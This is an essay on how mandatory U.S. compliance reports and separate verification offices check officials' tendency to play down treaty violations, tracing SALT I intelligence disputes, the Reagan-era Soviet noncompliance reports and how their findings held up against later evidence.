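# Mandatory compliance reports and separate verification offices as checks on playing down treaty violations

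## The problem, and the disputes of the 1970s that led Congress to act

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Few of them set up a court, so each party judges for itself whether the others comply, and governments have interests besides judging accurately. A president who wants another treaty, or a treaty partner's help on an unrelated matter, may prefer to say little about a breach of the previous one.

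The United States has tried to guard against that preference with compliance reports and a verification office. The law requires the executive branch to send Congress a report on whether the United States and other states keep their arms control commitments, and the first such report appeared in January 1984. The verification office judges whether agreements can be verified and whether the parties keep them. It is useful because it is separate from the negotiating office, which concludes and maintains agreements and so has a stake in their survival.

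Both remedies are meant to curb muting, which is withholding, delaying or softening evidence of a partner's violation for political or diplomatic reasons. The opposite error is overstatement, where officials report a violation more firmly than the evidence allows. Muting is hard to recognise from outside, because an official who holds back a report because the evidence is thin behaves, for a while, exactly like one who holds it back because a summit is coming. The quarrel over the SALT agreements of 1972 was largely about which of these motives explained officials' behaviour.

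### From evidence to response

Handling a suspicious act involves five steps. Satellites, radars or inspectors detect something. Analysts work out what it is. Lawyers and policy officials compare it with the text of the agreement and reach a compliance finding, the official judgement that a state is, is not or may not be meeting an obligation. Someone then decides who is told of the finding. Finally, the government acts on it or does nothing.

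A finding on whether a treaty was violated is separate from the intelligence behind it. By early 1975 American officials were reasonably confident that a Soviet air-defence radar, the SA-5, had tracked ballistic missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade either side to test such a radar "in an ABM mode", but whether the tracking counted as such a test depended partly on its purpose, which no sensor could detect. Findings are also graded, in terms such as "probable" or "almost certain", so an official can understate or overstate a finding by moving it one grade, without falsifying any fact.

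American usage now distinguishes compliance, which concerns legally binding obligations, from adherence, which concerns political commitments. The same conduct can fall under both. Senator McClure's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984) reprinted the fact sheet to Ronald Reagan's first report. In it, the administration treated Soviet encryption of missile test data as a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and of a political commitment afterwards. The treaty at issue was SALT II, which the United States had made clear in 1981 it would not ratify.

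A negotiating office has little influence over detection, because other agencies own the equipment. Its first chance to play down a violation comes during analysis, when it can limit how many people see the material and so how many might object. It has the most room in legal judgement, where it can read a vague clause generously or ask for another round of study, both of which look like diligence. Before publication, it may have a right of concurrence, which means the report cannot go out without its formal agreement. An office with only a right to be consulted can complain but cannot stop the report. An office that loses the argument over a finding can still press to move it into the classified annex, which cleared members of Congress can read but the public cannot. When the government must act on a finding, the office can raise the matter with the treaty partner in private and describe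 it at home as under discussion.

A reporting duty mainly affects whether findings are published. It sets a date and an audience, so Congress can notice when a report is missing, and because a report needs findings, it also pushes officials to finish the analysis and the legal judgement. It has much less effect on how the findings are worded. A separate office affects the analysis and the legal judgement directly, because they are written by people whose careers do not depend on the treaty. Neither remedy compels anyone to act on the findings. Both can also encourage overstatement. Staff whose job is to find violations have an incentive to find them, and an administration that dislikes a treaty can use a yearly report to Congress to argue against it.

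Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, claimed a further benefit in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). She wrote that the United States was the only government to publish such evaluations and that, because Congress demanded them, Congress and the executive branch had both spent decades building up expertise. She had an interest in the claim, but the requirement plausibly does build expertise, because an office that must report every year has to keep people who can write the report.

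### Iklé's question

The best-known statement of the problem, Fred Iklé's "After Detection" (1961) in *Foreign Affairs*, predates the remedies. Iklé complained that the debate on disarmament dwelt on how to catch violators and neglected what would happen next. In a passage that DeSutter quoted in *The Foreign Service Journal*, he wrote that whether a violator gains in the end depends on "the political and military consequences of a violation once it has been detected". A state that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the response has little to fear from detection.

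Iklé's study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), had listed the possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. The response depends heavily on the injured country's politics, and Iklé thought democracies were weak in this respect. To respond, leaders have to tell voters that an agreement they promoted has failed, and then ask for money to rebuild forces that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary. Waiting is easier as long as the evidence leaves room for doubt, so a clever violator will try to keep the evidence ambiguous.

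Winston Churchill had described the same reluctance in the House of Commons in November 1934, in a speech that McClure also reprinted. He was sure that the government knew about German rearmament but had shrunk from announcing it, because a foreign secretary who accused a great power of breaking a treaty "would immediately have had to make good his statement". A government that has no response to a violation therefore has a motive not to allege one.

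These reasons make muting likely, but they don't make it always a mistake. A government may lose more by wrecking a useful treaty over a marginal breach than by complaining quietly, and quiet complaints sometimes work. From 1973 to 1977, Iklé directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress had created in 1961 and which merged into the State Department in 1999. His term coincided with the first large American dispute about muting.

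### The "hold" on SALT I intelligence

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and took its complaints to a joint Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. The chief American architect of the agreements was Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and, from 1973, also secretary of state.

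Kissinger was also central to judging Soviet conduct. A Defense Department paper of January 1976 describes the procedure; James Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, forwarded it to the national security adviser with President Gerald Ford's comment. Small groups from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, ACDA and the National Security Council staff handled the intelligence, and only a few policy-makers in each department saw it. From early 1973, a working group decided whether the evidence raised a compliance question. Important or disputed cases went to a Verification Panel chaired by Kissinger, who had the most to lose from a finding of Soviet cheating. In every case, the president decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

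From late 1974, newspapers and members of Congress alleged that the Soviet Union was breaking the agreements and questioned how the administration was handling the evidence. A year later, a House committee under Otis Pike took up these allegations. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former chief of naval operations, testified before the committee, and its staff read CIA papers about a practice called the "SALT hold". Marsh and Hyland (1975), two aides to Ford, attached the papers to a White House memorandum.

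On 24 October 1972, five months after the signing, a steering group of senior intelligence officials discussed how to limit the circulation of its reports on SALT, according to a record by Ed Proctor, who ran the CIA's analytical side. In a draft note to Kissinger, the Director of Central Intelligence said he was withholding one of these reports from further circulation but could supply copies for the Verification Panel if Kissinger thought it appropriate. Proctor told the members not to pass the information on until the director had Kissinger's answer. Ray Cline, the head of intelligence at the State Department, replied that he had to keep his superiors informed of the group's findings, and Vincent de Poix of the Defense Intelligence Agency was in a similar position.

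The director, Richard Helms, said the next day that the group should handle only matters whose release would do no harm, and that anything else should stay inside one building until they were ready to have the word spread "all over town". Cline had also asked for a warning whenever the CIA was withholding something relevant to SALT, but Helms told Proctor not to respond.

These notes are good evidence for part of the charge, since the intelligence chiefs of two departments had instructions not to tell their own superiors what an interagency group had found until Kissinger had decided. They are poor evidence for the graver accusation that officials hid a violation, because most of the Soviet acts that later caused the quarrel had not yet begun in October 1972. The hold therefore looks more like a standing habit of control than a reaction to one embarrassing discovery.

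The CIA told the committee's staff that it had held a report on Soviet silo holes before sending it to the usual readers on 8 August 1973. Nixon had brought up new Soviet silos with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Washington in late June. If these were the same silos, as seems likely, Brezhnev learned of the American suspicion about six weeks before many of the American officials who would normally have read the report.

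Marsh and Hyland thought the committee's selection of papers was one-sided, and feared that readers without background would reach "conclusions that could be very adverse insofar as we are concerned". They wanted a broad public statement on verification early the next week, and advised colleagues to keep telephone conversations to a minimum. The timing was bad for them because the full House was about to consider a contempt resolution against Kissinger over separate papers on covert action. The House Select Committee on Intelligence, known as the Pike Committee, had voted 10 to 2 to recommend the resolution. The committee's report later covered the SALT papers in a section titled "Political control of intelligence".

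Zumwalt returned to the subject in 1984 with a different charge. *Kissinger Allegedly Withheld Soviet Plan to Violate SALT I* (Andrews, 1984), a *Washington Times* story, cited unnamed sources who claimed that Kissinger had suppressed an intercept from Brezhnev's car telephone in May 1972. The intercept allegedly revealed Soviet plans for a large new missile, the SS-19, and for a loophole that would allow it. Zumwalt would say only that somebody had withheld information "at the White House level", that he had learned of it after retiring in July 1974, and that it would have significantly hurt the agreement's chances in Congress. Kissinger's spokesman called the accusation "a malicious untruth". Kissinger declined to discuss intercepts and thought it a disgrace that anyone could make such accusations twelve years later.

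The charge is thinly sourced, and Andrews included a detail that is hard to reconcile with it, since earlier reports had described Kissinger as surprised by the SS-19. The charge also concerns what Congress knew before it approved SALT I, while the hold, which is documented, concerned what officials could learn once the agreements were in force.

### The Pentagon's answer

The Defense Department drafted its paper of January 1976 as an annex to a letter answering Senator William Proxmire. Ford thought it "may answer responsible critics". Before anything went to Congress, the head of the Pentagon's SALT task force sent the draft to the State Department for Kissinger's review. He also suggested notifying the Soviets at the same time as Congress. Kissinger was thus asked to review a reply to critics who accused him of controlling the evidence, and in practice such a review is close to concurrence,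 whatever the formal rule.

The drafters listed five issues that the United States had raised.

| Soviet conduct | When the US raised it | Position in January 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| New silos, from early 1973 | June 1973, and again in early 1975 | Open: probably launch-control centres, but the Soviets might convert them |
| More concealment of strategic weapons programmes in 1974 | Early 1975 | US closed discussion in April 1975, seeing no further expansion |
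| SS-19, about 50 per cent larger by volume than the missile before it | Early 1975 | No breach of the text; under negotiation for SALT II |
| SA-5 radar tracking ballistic missiles | February 1975 | Activity stopped; US treated the matter as closed |
| New ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula | December 1975 | Open; US studying the Soviet reply |

The drafters found no clear-cut violation to America's detriment in any of these, though they called the radar tracking "debatable". They acknowledged that officials had at first been reluctant to circulate the facts, fearing for the continuing talks and for intelligence sources, and because accusing a state of breaking a treaty is a grave step. The drafters denied that this reluctance had delayed any complaint to Moscow, but conceded that without a reasoned public account it may have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating". The two sides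 had also agreed to keep the commission's proceedings private unless both commissioners consented. In January 1975 the Soviet commissioner, whose government was under suspicion, invoked that rule against American press stories.

Caution did keep the administration from overstating violations. American analysts came to accept the Soviet explanation of the silos. In October and November 1975, an early-warning satellite detected events that suggested Soviet lasers were interfering with it. The press reported this, and analysts then traced the events to fires along broken gas pipelines.

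The claim of promptness is weaker. American sensors detected the suspect radar signal several times in 1973 and linked it to missile flights in April 1974, but the United States did not raise it until February 1975. Analysts may have needed that long to be sure. But the silos, the concealment, the SS-19 and the radar were all raised in the commission during a single special session that opened on 28 January 1975, a few weeks after the allegations reached the newspapers. That timing is consistent with publicity having hurried officials along, though it proves little by itself. The complaint about the radar seems to have worked, since the United States detected no more such tracking after late February.

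Officials had meanwhile been speaking of "ambiguities". The drafters defended the word, which comes from the ABM Treaty, but admitted that it may have added to the confusion. An undated CIA note, *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues*, shows more clearly how carefully officials could choose their words. Its author expected the American commissioner's instructions to let him discuss the dismantling of old weapons without any agenda item labelled compliance. Officials could then tell anyone who asked that "we are not discussing compliance issues with the USSR". The complaint would still go ahead, but a member of Congress who asked whether compliance was being discussed would get a misleading answer.

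### The duty of 1977 and the accounts of 1978

Congress's first statutory step dealt with future treaties. On 17 August 1977 it added a section on verification to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. The section originally required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to report to Congress on the verification of arms control proposals and agreements. Counsel Stack's *Verification of compliance* gives its current text and history. The duty now belongs to the secretary of state, who must report, in good time or when an appropriate committee asks, how far the United States can verify the parts of an agreement it has concluded, and any significant loss of its ability to verify one already in force.

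The amendment followed the Pike hearings by less than two years, but senators were also thinking about SALT II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) records a closed hearing in November 1977 at which John Glenn told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that verification was the key to selling the treaty to the American people and to Glenn himself. Glenn doubted that anyone could count the warheads on a Soviet missile by watching tests, because the Soviets could release four or five from a mounting built for 50 or 75. Vance replied that nobody would risk relying on a system they had never tested. He also acknowledged that one might have to weigh a treaty with some unverifiable elements against no treaty.

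On 1 February 1978 the committee's chairman, John Sparkman, asked for a report under the new provision. Paul Warnke, the director of ACDA, answered on 23 February that the expected treaty was "adequately verifiable", meaning he had high confidence that the United States would detect noncompliance before it could significantly affect American interests. He said some cheating might go unnoticed, but not enough to alter the strategic balance. He added that a slightly less than 50 per cent chance of detection would mean low confidence for American monitors but would probably look like a high risk to Soviet planners.

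This was an obviously flawed check on playing down violations, because Warnke was vouching for the verifiability of a treaty he was also negotiating as chair of the American delegation to the SALT talks. Other agencies had agreed to the text, which was some safeguard. But Warnke rested part of his case on a disputed claim about SALT I, writing that the United States had promptly raised any unusual or ambiguous activity and that the Soviets knew it would call them to account. If the earlier record had been played down, the next treaty would have looked easier to police.

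The committee had also asked for an account of Soviet conduct under SALT I, which entered the *Congressional Record* on 28 February. The State Department then published the material on compliance and verification together in a fourteen-page pamphlet, *SALT one, compliance* (1978). According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report of the time, Vance admitted that Moscow had taken full advantage of loopholes but found no clear-cut violations. One of his critics, Melvin Laird, who was defence secretary in 1972, had written a *Reader's Digest* article titled "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating!"

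The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, reviewed the department's account issue by issue in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). It largely agreed about the silos. The United States had closed the matter in early 1977, and it seemed implausible that Moscow would risk installing some 150 illegal missiles that satellites would almost certainly detect. Its doubts about old launchers were better founded. The Soviet Union was due to dismantle 51 replaced launchers by 1976, and it was late with 41. Soviet delegates admitted the delay before the Americans could complain, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed that no more submarines with missile launchers would begin sea trials until then. The department reported "minor procedural discrepancies" since that time, but said the launchers could no longer fire.

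"No clear-cut violation" is a generous description of a missed deadline that the Soviets had admitted, but it is defensible because the delay did no evident military harm. On the SS-19, the State Department's lawyers had the better case, because the Soviets had openly refused the American definition of a heavy missile and a unilateral statement does not bind the other party. But the tone had softened since 1976, when Pentagon drafters wrote of "utter disregard" for the American statement and a possible circumvention of the Interim Agreement. In the passage that Heritage quotes, the State Department noted only that the missile's size was not a violation and had led the United States to raise the issue.

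Heritage's larger complaint was that legal argument obscured what Soviet behaviour revealed about Soviet intentions. It may be sound to weigh those intentions when deciding whether to sign another treaty, but using them to judge compliance invites overstatement, because a series of lawful acts can then support an accusation that none of them would justify alone.

Sparkman's committee got its account of SALT I because it asked for one. The 1977 duty covered whether the United States could verify an agreement, but no law yet required a president to tell Congress when another party had broken an agreement. Congress added that requirement in the ACDA authorisation for fiscal year 1984.

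## The Reagan reports on Soviet noncompliance, 1984 to 1991

Under the new one-sentence requirement, the president had to send Congress a report on Soviet compliance or noncompliance with existing arms control agreements. The requirement did not cover American conduct, and for the rest of the 1980s the compliance reports examined only the Soviet Union.

According to the White House (1984), Ronald Reagan set up a senior group on verification in 1982 and, about a year before the first report, an interagency Arms Control Verification Committee under his national security adviser. Some conservatives still thought he was too quiet about Soviet violations. American satellites had photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. In August 1983, a visiting fellow complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the administration had been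 "strangely silent".

A late 1984 Time article, *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, attributed the first report largely to pressure from three Republican senators, James McClure, Steven Symms and Jesse Helms. Their adviser, David Sullivan, was a former CIA analyst who specialised in collecting evidence of Soviet cheating on SALT. He had worked briefly at ACDA, which fired him in March 1981 after he sought approval for what one official remembered as a "laundry list of every Soviet misdeed since the birth of Lenin". The members of Congress who pressed hardest for a report were therefore already sure what it should find.

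### The seven findings of January 1984

Reagan sent the report on 23 January 1984. For each of seven issues, officials set out the legal status of the agreement, the obligation, the question they studied and their finding.

The gravest finding combined two charges: that the Soviet Union kept an offensive biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids, and that it had helped to produce, supply and use toxins and chemical agents in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, in attacks that became known as "yellow rain". A much less serious finding concerned Zapad-81, a military exercise held in September 1981. The Soviet notice of the exercise left out details required by the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment that called for advance notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops.

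The ABM Treaty covered the Krasnoyarsk radar. Early-warning radars can also help guide a missile defence, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Krasnoyarsk is deep inside Siberia. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

Three more issues arose under SALT II: the encryption of missile test data, the testing of the SS-25 missile, and the suspected deployment of the SS-16, which the treaty banned outright. The remaining issue arose under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had ratified neither treaty.

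In its fact sheet, the administration stated how certain it was of each charge. It found definite violations on biological and toxin weapons, Zapad-81 and encryption. It called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, the SS-16 and SS-25 "probable" violations, and the nuclear tests a "likely" violation. It acknowledged that the evidence on both missiles and the tests was ambiguous.

Reagan's covering message was less careful in one place. SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviets had declared the SS-24 as theirs. They described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. The administration answered that the SS-25 was probably a second new type, and that if it was only a modernised old one, it broke another rule, on the minimum weight of the warhead section. The weight rule applied only to existing types, so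 the missile could not have broken both rules. The weight charge also rested on data from a single test. The message nevertheless counted the missile twice, listing the weight rule among the provisions that the Soviet Union "is violating" and then adding the probable breach of the limit on new types.

### A harsher report that the White House held back

Reagan already had a longer list of accusations. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens attached to ACDA, had spent a year on *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments: 1958–1983*. The panel sent it to him in December 1983, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, and he kept it for ten months, saying he had not had time to study it.

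Congress forced the release of the report through an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, which Representative Jim Courter of New Jersey offered on 31 May 1984 and called a "full-disclosure amendment". The debate is in the Reagan Library's *Arms Control and Disarmament, General Advisory Committee on*, a folder of White House papers. Norm Dicks of Washington asked whether Courter wanted the report in order to undercut existing agreements. Courter denied it and said the report would probably show Soviet compliance with some of them. Dicks also objected that the two governments were supposed to settle such questions in secret in the Standing Consultative Commission. The managers of the bill accepted the amendment. Its final version gave the president 30 days after enactment to send Congress the text, minus any material that would compromise intelligence sources or national security,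 and 60 days to send an unclassified version.

A *Washington Post* story by Walter Pincus in the same folder describes what caused the delay. State Department officials had tried to keep the report secret because they feared its unproved allegations and tough conclusions would anger Moscow. Pentagon officials wanted it released as proof that future treaties needed tight verification. In September 1984 the White House put off the release again because the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was coming to Washington for talks.

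The unclassified summary finally went to Congress on 10 October. It described 17 incidents, which the committee classed as nine violations, two probable violations, four breaches of political commitments and two circumventions. By the committee's count, the Soviet Union had broken about half of its arms control agreements. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House*, Reagan (1984) called the committee bipartisan and independent but added that no government agency had reviewed or approved its methods or conclusions. Only the two intelligence committees received the classified text.

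There were respectable reasons for keeping a distance from the panel. Time described most of its members as hawks and arms control sceptics, and reported that they had relied heavily on data that Sullivan gathered and interpreted. The Arms Control Association, a research and lobbying group, dismissed the findings as "largely stale claims". One claim was that the Soviets had sent aircraft carriers through the Turkish straits in breach of the Montreux Convention of 1936, which the United States had never signed. Reagan's own January report already contained most of the recent and serious charges.

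But doubts about the report's quality do not explain why it had to wait until Gromyko had left. A White House official told Time that the administration could not have embraced the report "even if we believed it", because doing so would have been "the kiss of death for arms control". This was a clear case of playing down alleged violations. At his first press conference, Reagan had accused Soviet leaders of lying and cheating, but he still had a motive to play down violations because he also wanted an agreement.

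The committee judged the "near total reliance on secret diplomacy" largely ineffective, but suggested that public accusations about chemical and toxin weapons in Afghanistan might have helped limit their use.

### How the findings moved after 1984

Congressional negotiators on the 1984 defence bill soon requested an update by 1 December. According to White House papers in the Reagan Library, Congress would use it in deciding whether to release money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile.

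A participant quoted by Time called that autumn's drafting "a knockdown, drag-out, blood-on-the-floor free-for-all". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, led those who wanted the most categorical reading of the evidence. State Department officials preferred the phrase "questionable activities", partly because they thought it more accurate and partly to protect a meeting with Gromyko planned for January. Some intelligence analysts found the data more ambiguous than Perle's side did, and the CIA worried that a public case would reveal its sources. The United States had no separate verification office to settle the matter, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had to negotiate the wording between the State Department, which wanted talks, and the Pentagon, which distrusted them. Sullivan warned that his senators did not want a report that was "watered down and full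 of divided opinion".

The update of 1 February 1985 made firmer findings. Later that year Congress made the reports annual in Public Law 99-145, according to *NSDD 202*, a presidential directive of December 1985. Further reports followed on 23 December 1985, 10 March 1987 and 2 December 1987. The table shows the main grades from the 1984 fact sheet and from Reagan's messages to Congress of February 1985 and March 1987, both titled *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*.

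| Soviet conduct | January 1984 | February 1985 | March 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological programme and toxin weapons | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new missile type | Probable violation | Violation | Violation |
| Encryption of missile test data | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Probable violation | Probable violation |
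| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation, under review |
| Notice of the Zapad-81 exercise | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Radioactive debris from underground tests | Not covered | Violation | Violation |
| Testing air defences together with ABM components | Not covered | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Mobile ABM components | Not covered | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, but a potential violation |

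Two of the original seven findings, on the radar and the SS-25, became firmer within a year. Sullivan's side had wanted that, but there were also nonpolitical reasons for it. Work on the radar had continued, and in January 1984 the analysts had usable data from only one SS-25 test. In February 1985 Reagan also found the Soviet Union in compliance with the SALT I rules on dismantled missile sites and submarines. By 1987 he had reversed the finding on the sites because the Soviets were using some of them to support the SS-25.

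The grades were less orderly than they look in a table. The March 1987 report called the evidence on joint testing of air defences and ABM components "insufficient fully to assess compliance", but still found that the Soviet Union had probably committed a violation. The evidence on whether air defence missiles could stop ballistic missiles was too thin for any verdict. Yet all six ABM findings in that report, including the two on which officials could reach no conclusion, contained the same warning that the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory". Heritage's 1978 critique of SALT I had also been weak because it added doubtful acts together in this way.

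Readers of the public versions also saw less than Congress did. In 1985 Reagan acknowledged that he was not disclosing some issues still under review. *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, a *Washington Times* story (Gertz 1986), reported that the secret version of December 1985 listed ten major violations and the public one nine. The rule behind such omissions appears in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret White House order of 1987, under which the unclassified report left out anything that American diplomats had not yet raised with Moscow. This was a reasonable courtesy to a treaty partner, but it meant that a negotiating office could keep an issue out of the public report by not raising it.

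Outside the government the totals varied even more. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985), a group of self-described "loyal Reagan supporters" urged the president that September to raise 32 reported or confirmed violations with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The total depended mostly on how one divided up the violations, and it was a poor measure of their seriousness.

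In his December 1987 report, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1987) left out SALT II, which the United States had stopped observing, and promised a later report on the 150-kiloton limit. He also dropped the complaint about military exercises, since Soviet notices had met a new agreement made in Stockholm in 1986. He added one violation because parts of an ABM radar had appeared at an electronics plant in Gomel, though he conceded that they were probably not there to defend Gomel.

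*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review by an assistant secretary of state, describes the Soviet concessions recorded in the later reports. The 1988 report credited the Soviets with fixing some problems under the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and letting American experts visit sites connected with the ABM disputes. In 1990 the administration described "an encouraging change", and in 1991 it reported that the Soviets had begun to take the Krasnoyarsk radar apart.

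### The findings against later evidence

Much of what the reports alleged is now easier to judge, though not all of it equally.

| Finding | Firmest grade, 1984 to 1987 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty | Violation | Correct: Soviet admission in 1989 |
| Offensive biological weapons programme | Violation | Correct: Russian admission in 1992 |
| "Yellow rain" toxin attacks | Violation | Disputed, with most of the scientific evidence against it |
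| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Not borne out |
| SS-25 and encryption under SALT II | Violation | Facts right, reading of the treaty disputed |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Unsettled |
| Preparation of a nationwide ABM defence | "May be preparing" | Not borne out |

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded in October 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation and promised to eliminate it. Some of the administration's critics had misjudged it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich called the Soviet account "fairly credible". They thought the radar was probably meant to direct attacks on satellites, because the site was so poor for early warning. Missiles fired at eastern Siberia by submarines in the Bering Sea, more than 5,000 kilometres away, would stay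 below the radar's horizon. They rejected the possibility that the builders had chosen the site because it had a railway line and firm ground instead of Arctic permafrost. Former Soviet officials later gave much the same explanation they had rejected, saying that it was an early-warning radar and that a site farther north would have cost too much.

That explanation also undermines the wider charge. Putting an early-warning radar in the wrong place to save money breaks the treaty, but it does not amount to starting a national missile defence, which the Soviet Union never built.

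Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials had based their accusation partly on a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which they blamed on an accident at a military laboratory and the Soviets blamed on contaminated meat. Yeltsin accepted that the military was responsible, and in 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Secret American reports were less reliable on the details. *Soviet violations broader than told* (Acres, 1984), a *Washington Times* story, cited a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate of about 200 deaths from an explosion, whereas Meselson's team could identify fewer than 70 and attributed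 them to an escape of spores.

Meselson disputed the yellow rain accusation, which rested on refugees' testimony and on traces of trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds, in a small number of samples. He and others found that the yellow spots on leaves and rocks consisted largely of pollen with its contents digested. They concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms, and they saw such showers in Thailand in 1984. British and American government laboratories tested many more samples without confirming the toxins, and American investigators in the region found many of the witnesses' accounts unreliable. Defenders of the charge reply that bees do not explain the illnesses refugees described and that toxins can decay before a sample reaches a laboratory, but neither point confirms that toxins were used.

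The administration responded poorly to this in its reports. In March 1987 Reagan acknowledged that there had been no confirmed lethal attack since the beginning of 1984 and that a year of studies had produced "no positive results", but he saw no basis for amending the earlier finding. Failure to confirm new attacks does not disprove old ones, but by then the question was whether the original samples and interviews met the "strict standards of evidence" that officials were applying to new reports. The 1984 finding had also put yellow rain and the biological weapons programme under one heading, so the strong evidence for the programme made the weak charge about yellow rain seem more credible. The advisory committee had suggested that publicity limited the attacks, but if Meselson was right, there had been no attacks.

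**The 150-kiloton limit.** Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the waves it sends through the Earth. In simplified form,

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude of the waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is about 0.75, and a depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. American analysts knew their own yields best in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the surface absorbs much of the signal. At the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, the rock is colder and the same explosion registers more strongly. Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and they disagreed about its size. A small mistake matters a great deal. If the correction is too small by 0.2, the estimated yield is too large by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a test of exactly 150 kilotons appears to be one of nearly 280.

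In 1984, an official told reporters that 11 Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Acres cited a Defense Department analysis that put the number at 14 since 1978, with at least five at 300 kilotons or more. The official's figure was closer to the truth than the Pentagon's figures, which Acres presented as the stronger evidence.

The administration deserves some credit for re-examining its finding. Reagan's 1987 directive ordered studies of both seismic and other methods, and his public report that March warned that the finding might change. In August and September 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using a cable close to the charge to track the shock wave as it crushed the rock. The results supported the larger correction. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded the same year that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with observing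 the limit. The joint measurement in Kazakhstan removed the main reason for suspecting large breaches, although it could not establish the yield of every earlier test, and the two sides had agreed from the start to excuse one or two slight breaches a year. Pike and Rich had pointed out in 1984 that ratifying the treaty would have obliged the Soviets to hand over the data needed to settle the argument.

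**The SALT II charges.** The Soviets built and deployed the SS-25 and encrypted their test data. The dispute was over whether the text of SALT II prohibited these actions. The treaty defined a new type by differences of more than 5 per cent in features such as length, weight and diameter. Time reported that American intelligence agencies were convinced the SS-25 was new, while some analysts thought a loophole might allow it. The treaty banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and a state that has hidden its data can always deny that it did so. The next strategic arms treaty, START, avoided that argument by prohibiting encryption of most flight-test data. On the SS-16, the official finding was never stronger than "probable", and the public findings did not include the claim of 180 to 200 deployed missiles that Acres took from a secret Pentagon analysis.

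The qualified findings were mostly the ones that turned out to be wrong or doubtful, so the hedging helped show which findings were less reliable. Yellow rain is the exception, and a serious one, because officials accused another state, without any qualification, of using toxins in war.

### Whom the reports served

Pike and Rich, whose article was subtitled "much less than meets the eye", objected mainly to the importance the administration attached to the charges. The United States had some 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviets could hardly attack, and a single unfinished radar did not threaten them, though losing the ABM Treaty would. The reports seldom weighed violations in this way. Reagan wrote in December 1987 that no violation could be considered minor, though his own text described the debris from Soviet nuclear tests as having no apparent military significance. Hafemeister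 (2005) made the same complaint in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, finding that an executive branch study meant to weigh the military benefits and losses of arms control had "belabored smaller issues" and never made the assessment.

Critics also objected that the reports were one-sided. *Scientific American* summarised its April 1986 article *Can the U.S. Trust the U.S.S.R.?* with the remark that neither country was "beyond reproach" in observing SALT. The Soviets had complaints too, but the best known, about new American radars in Texas and Georgia, was weak because both radars stood near the edge of the country. The law required reporting only on the Soviet Union, so it could not produce a comparison of the two countries in any case.

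Critics charged that officials used the findings to get rid of arms control. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) accused the administration of using "incessant rhetoric" about noncompliance to manipulate public attitudes. There is good evidence that some people had this use in mind. Time reported in late 1984 that hardliners seemed to hope a tough report would prepare the way for abandoning SALT. Reagan abandoned it in May 1986, citing the pattern of Soviet violations as his primary reason. The following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*, six House Republicans argued that the Soviets had cheated so much that any treaty they would accept was inherently unverifiable, a view under which no compliance report could ever support an agreement.

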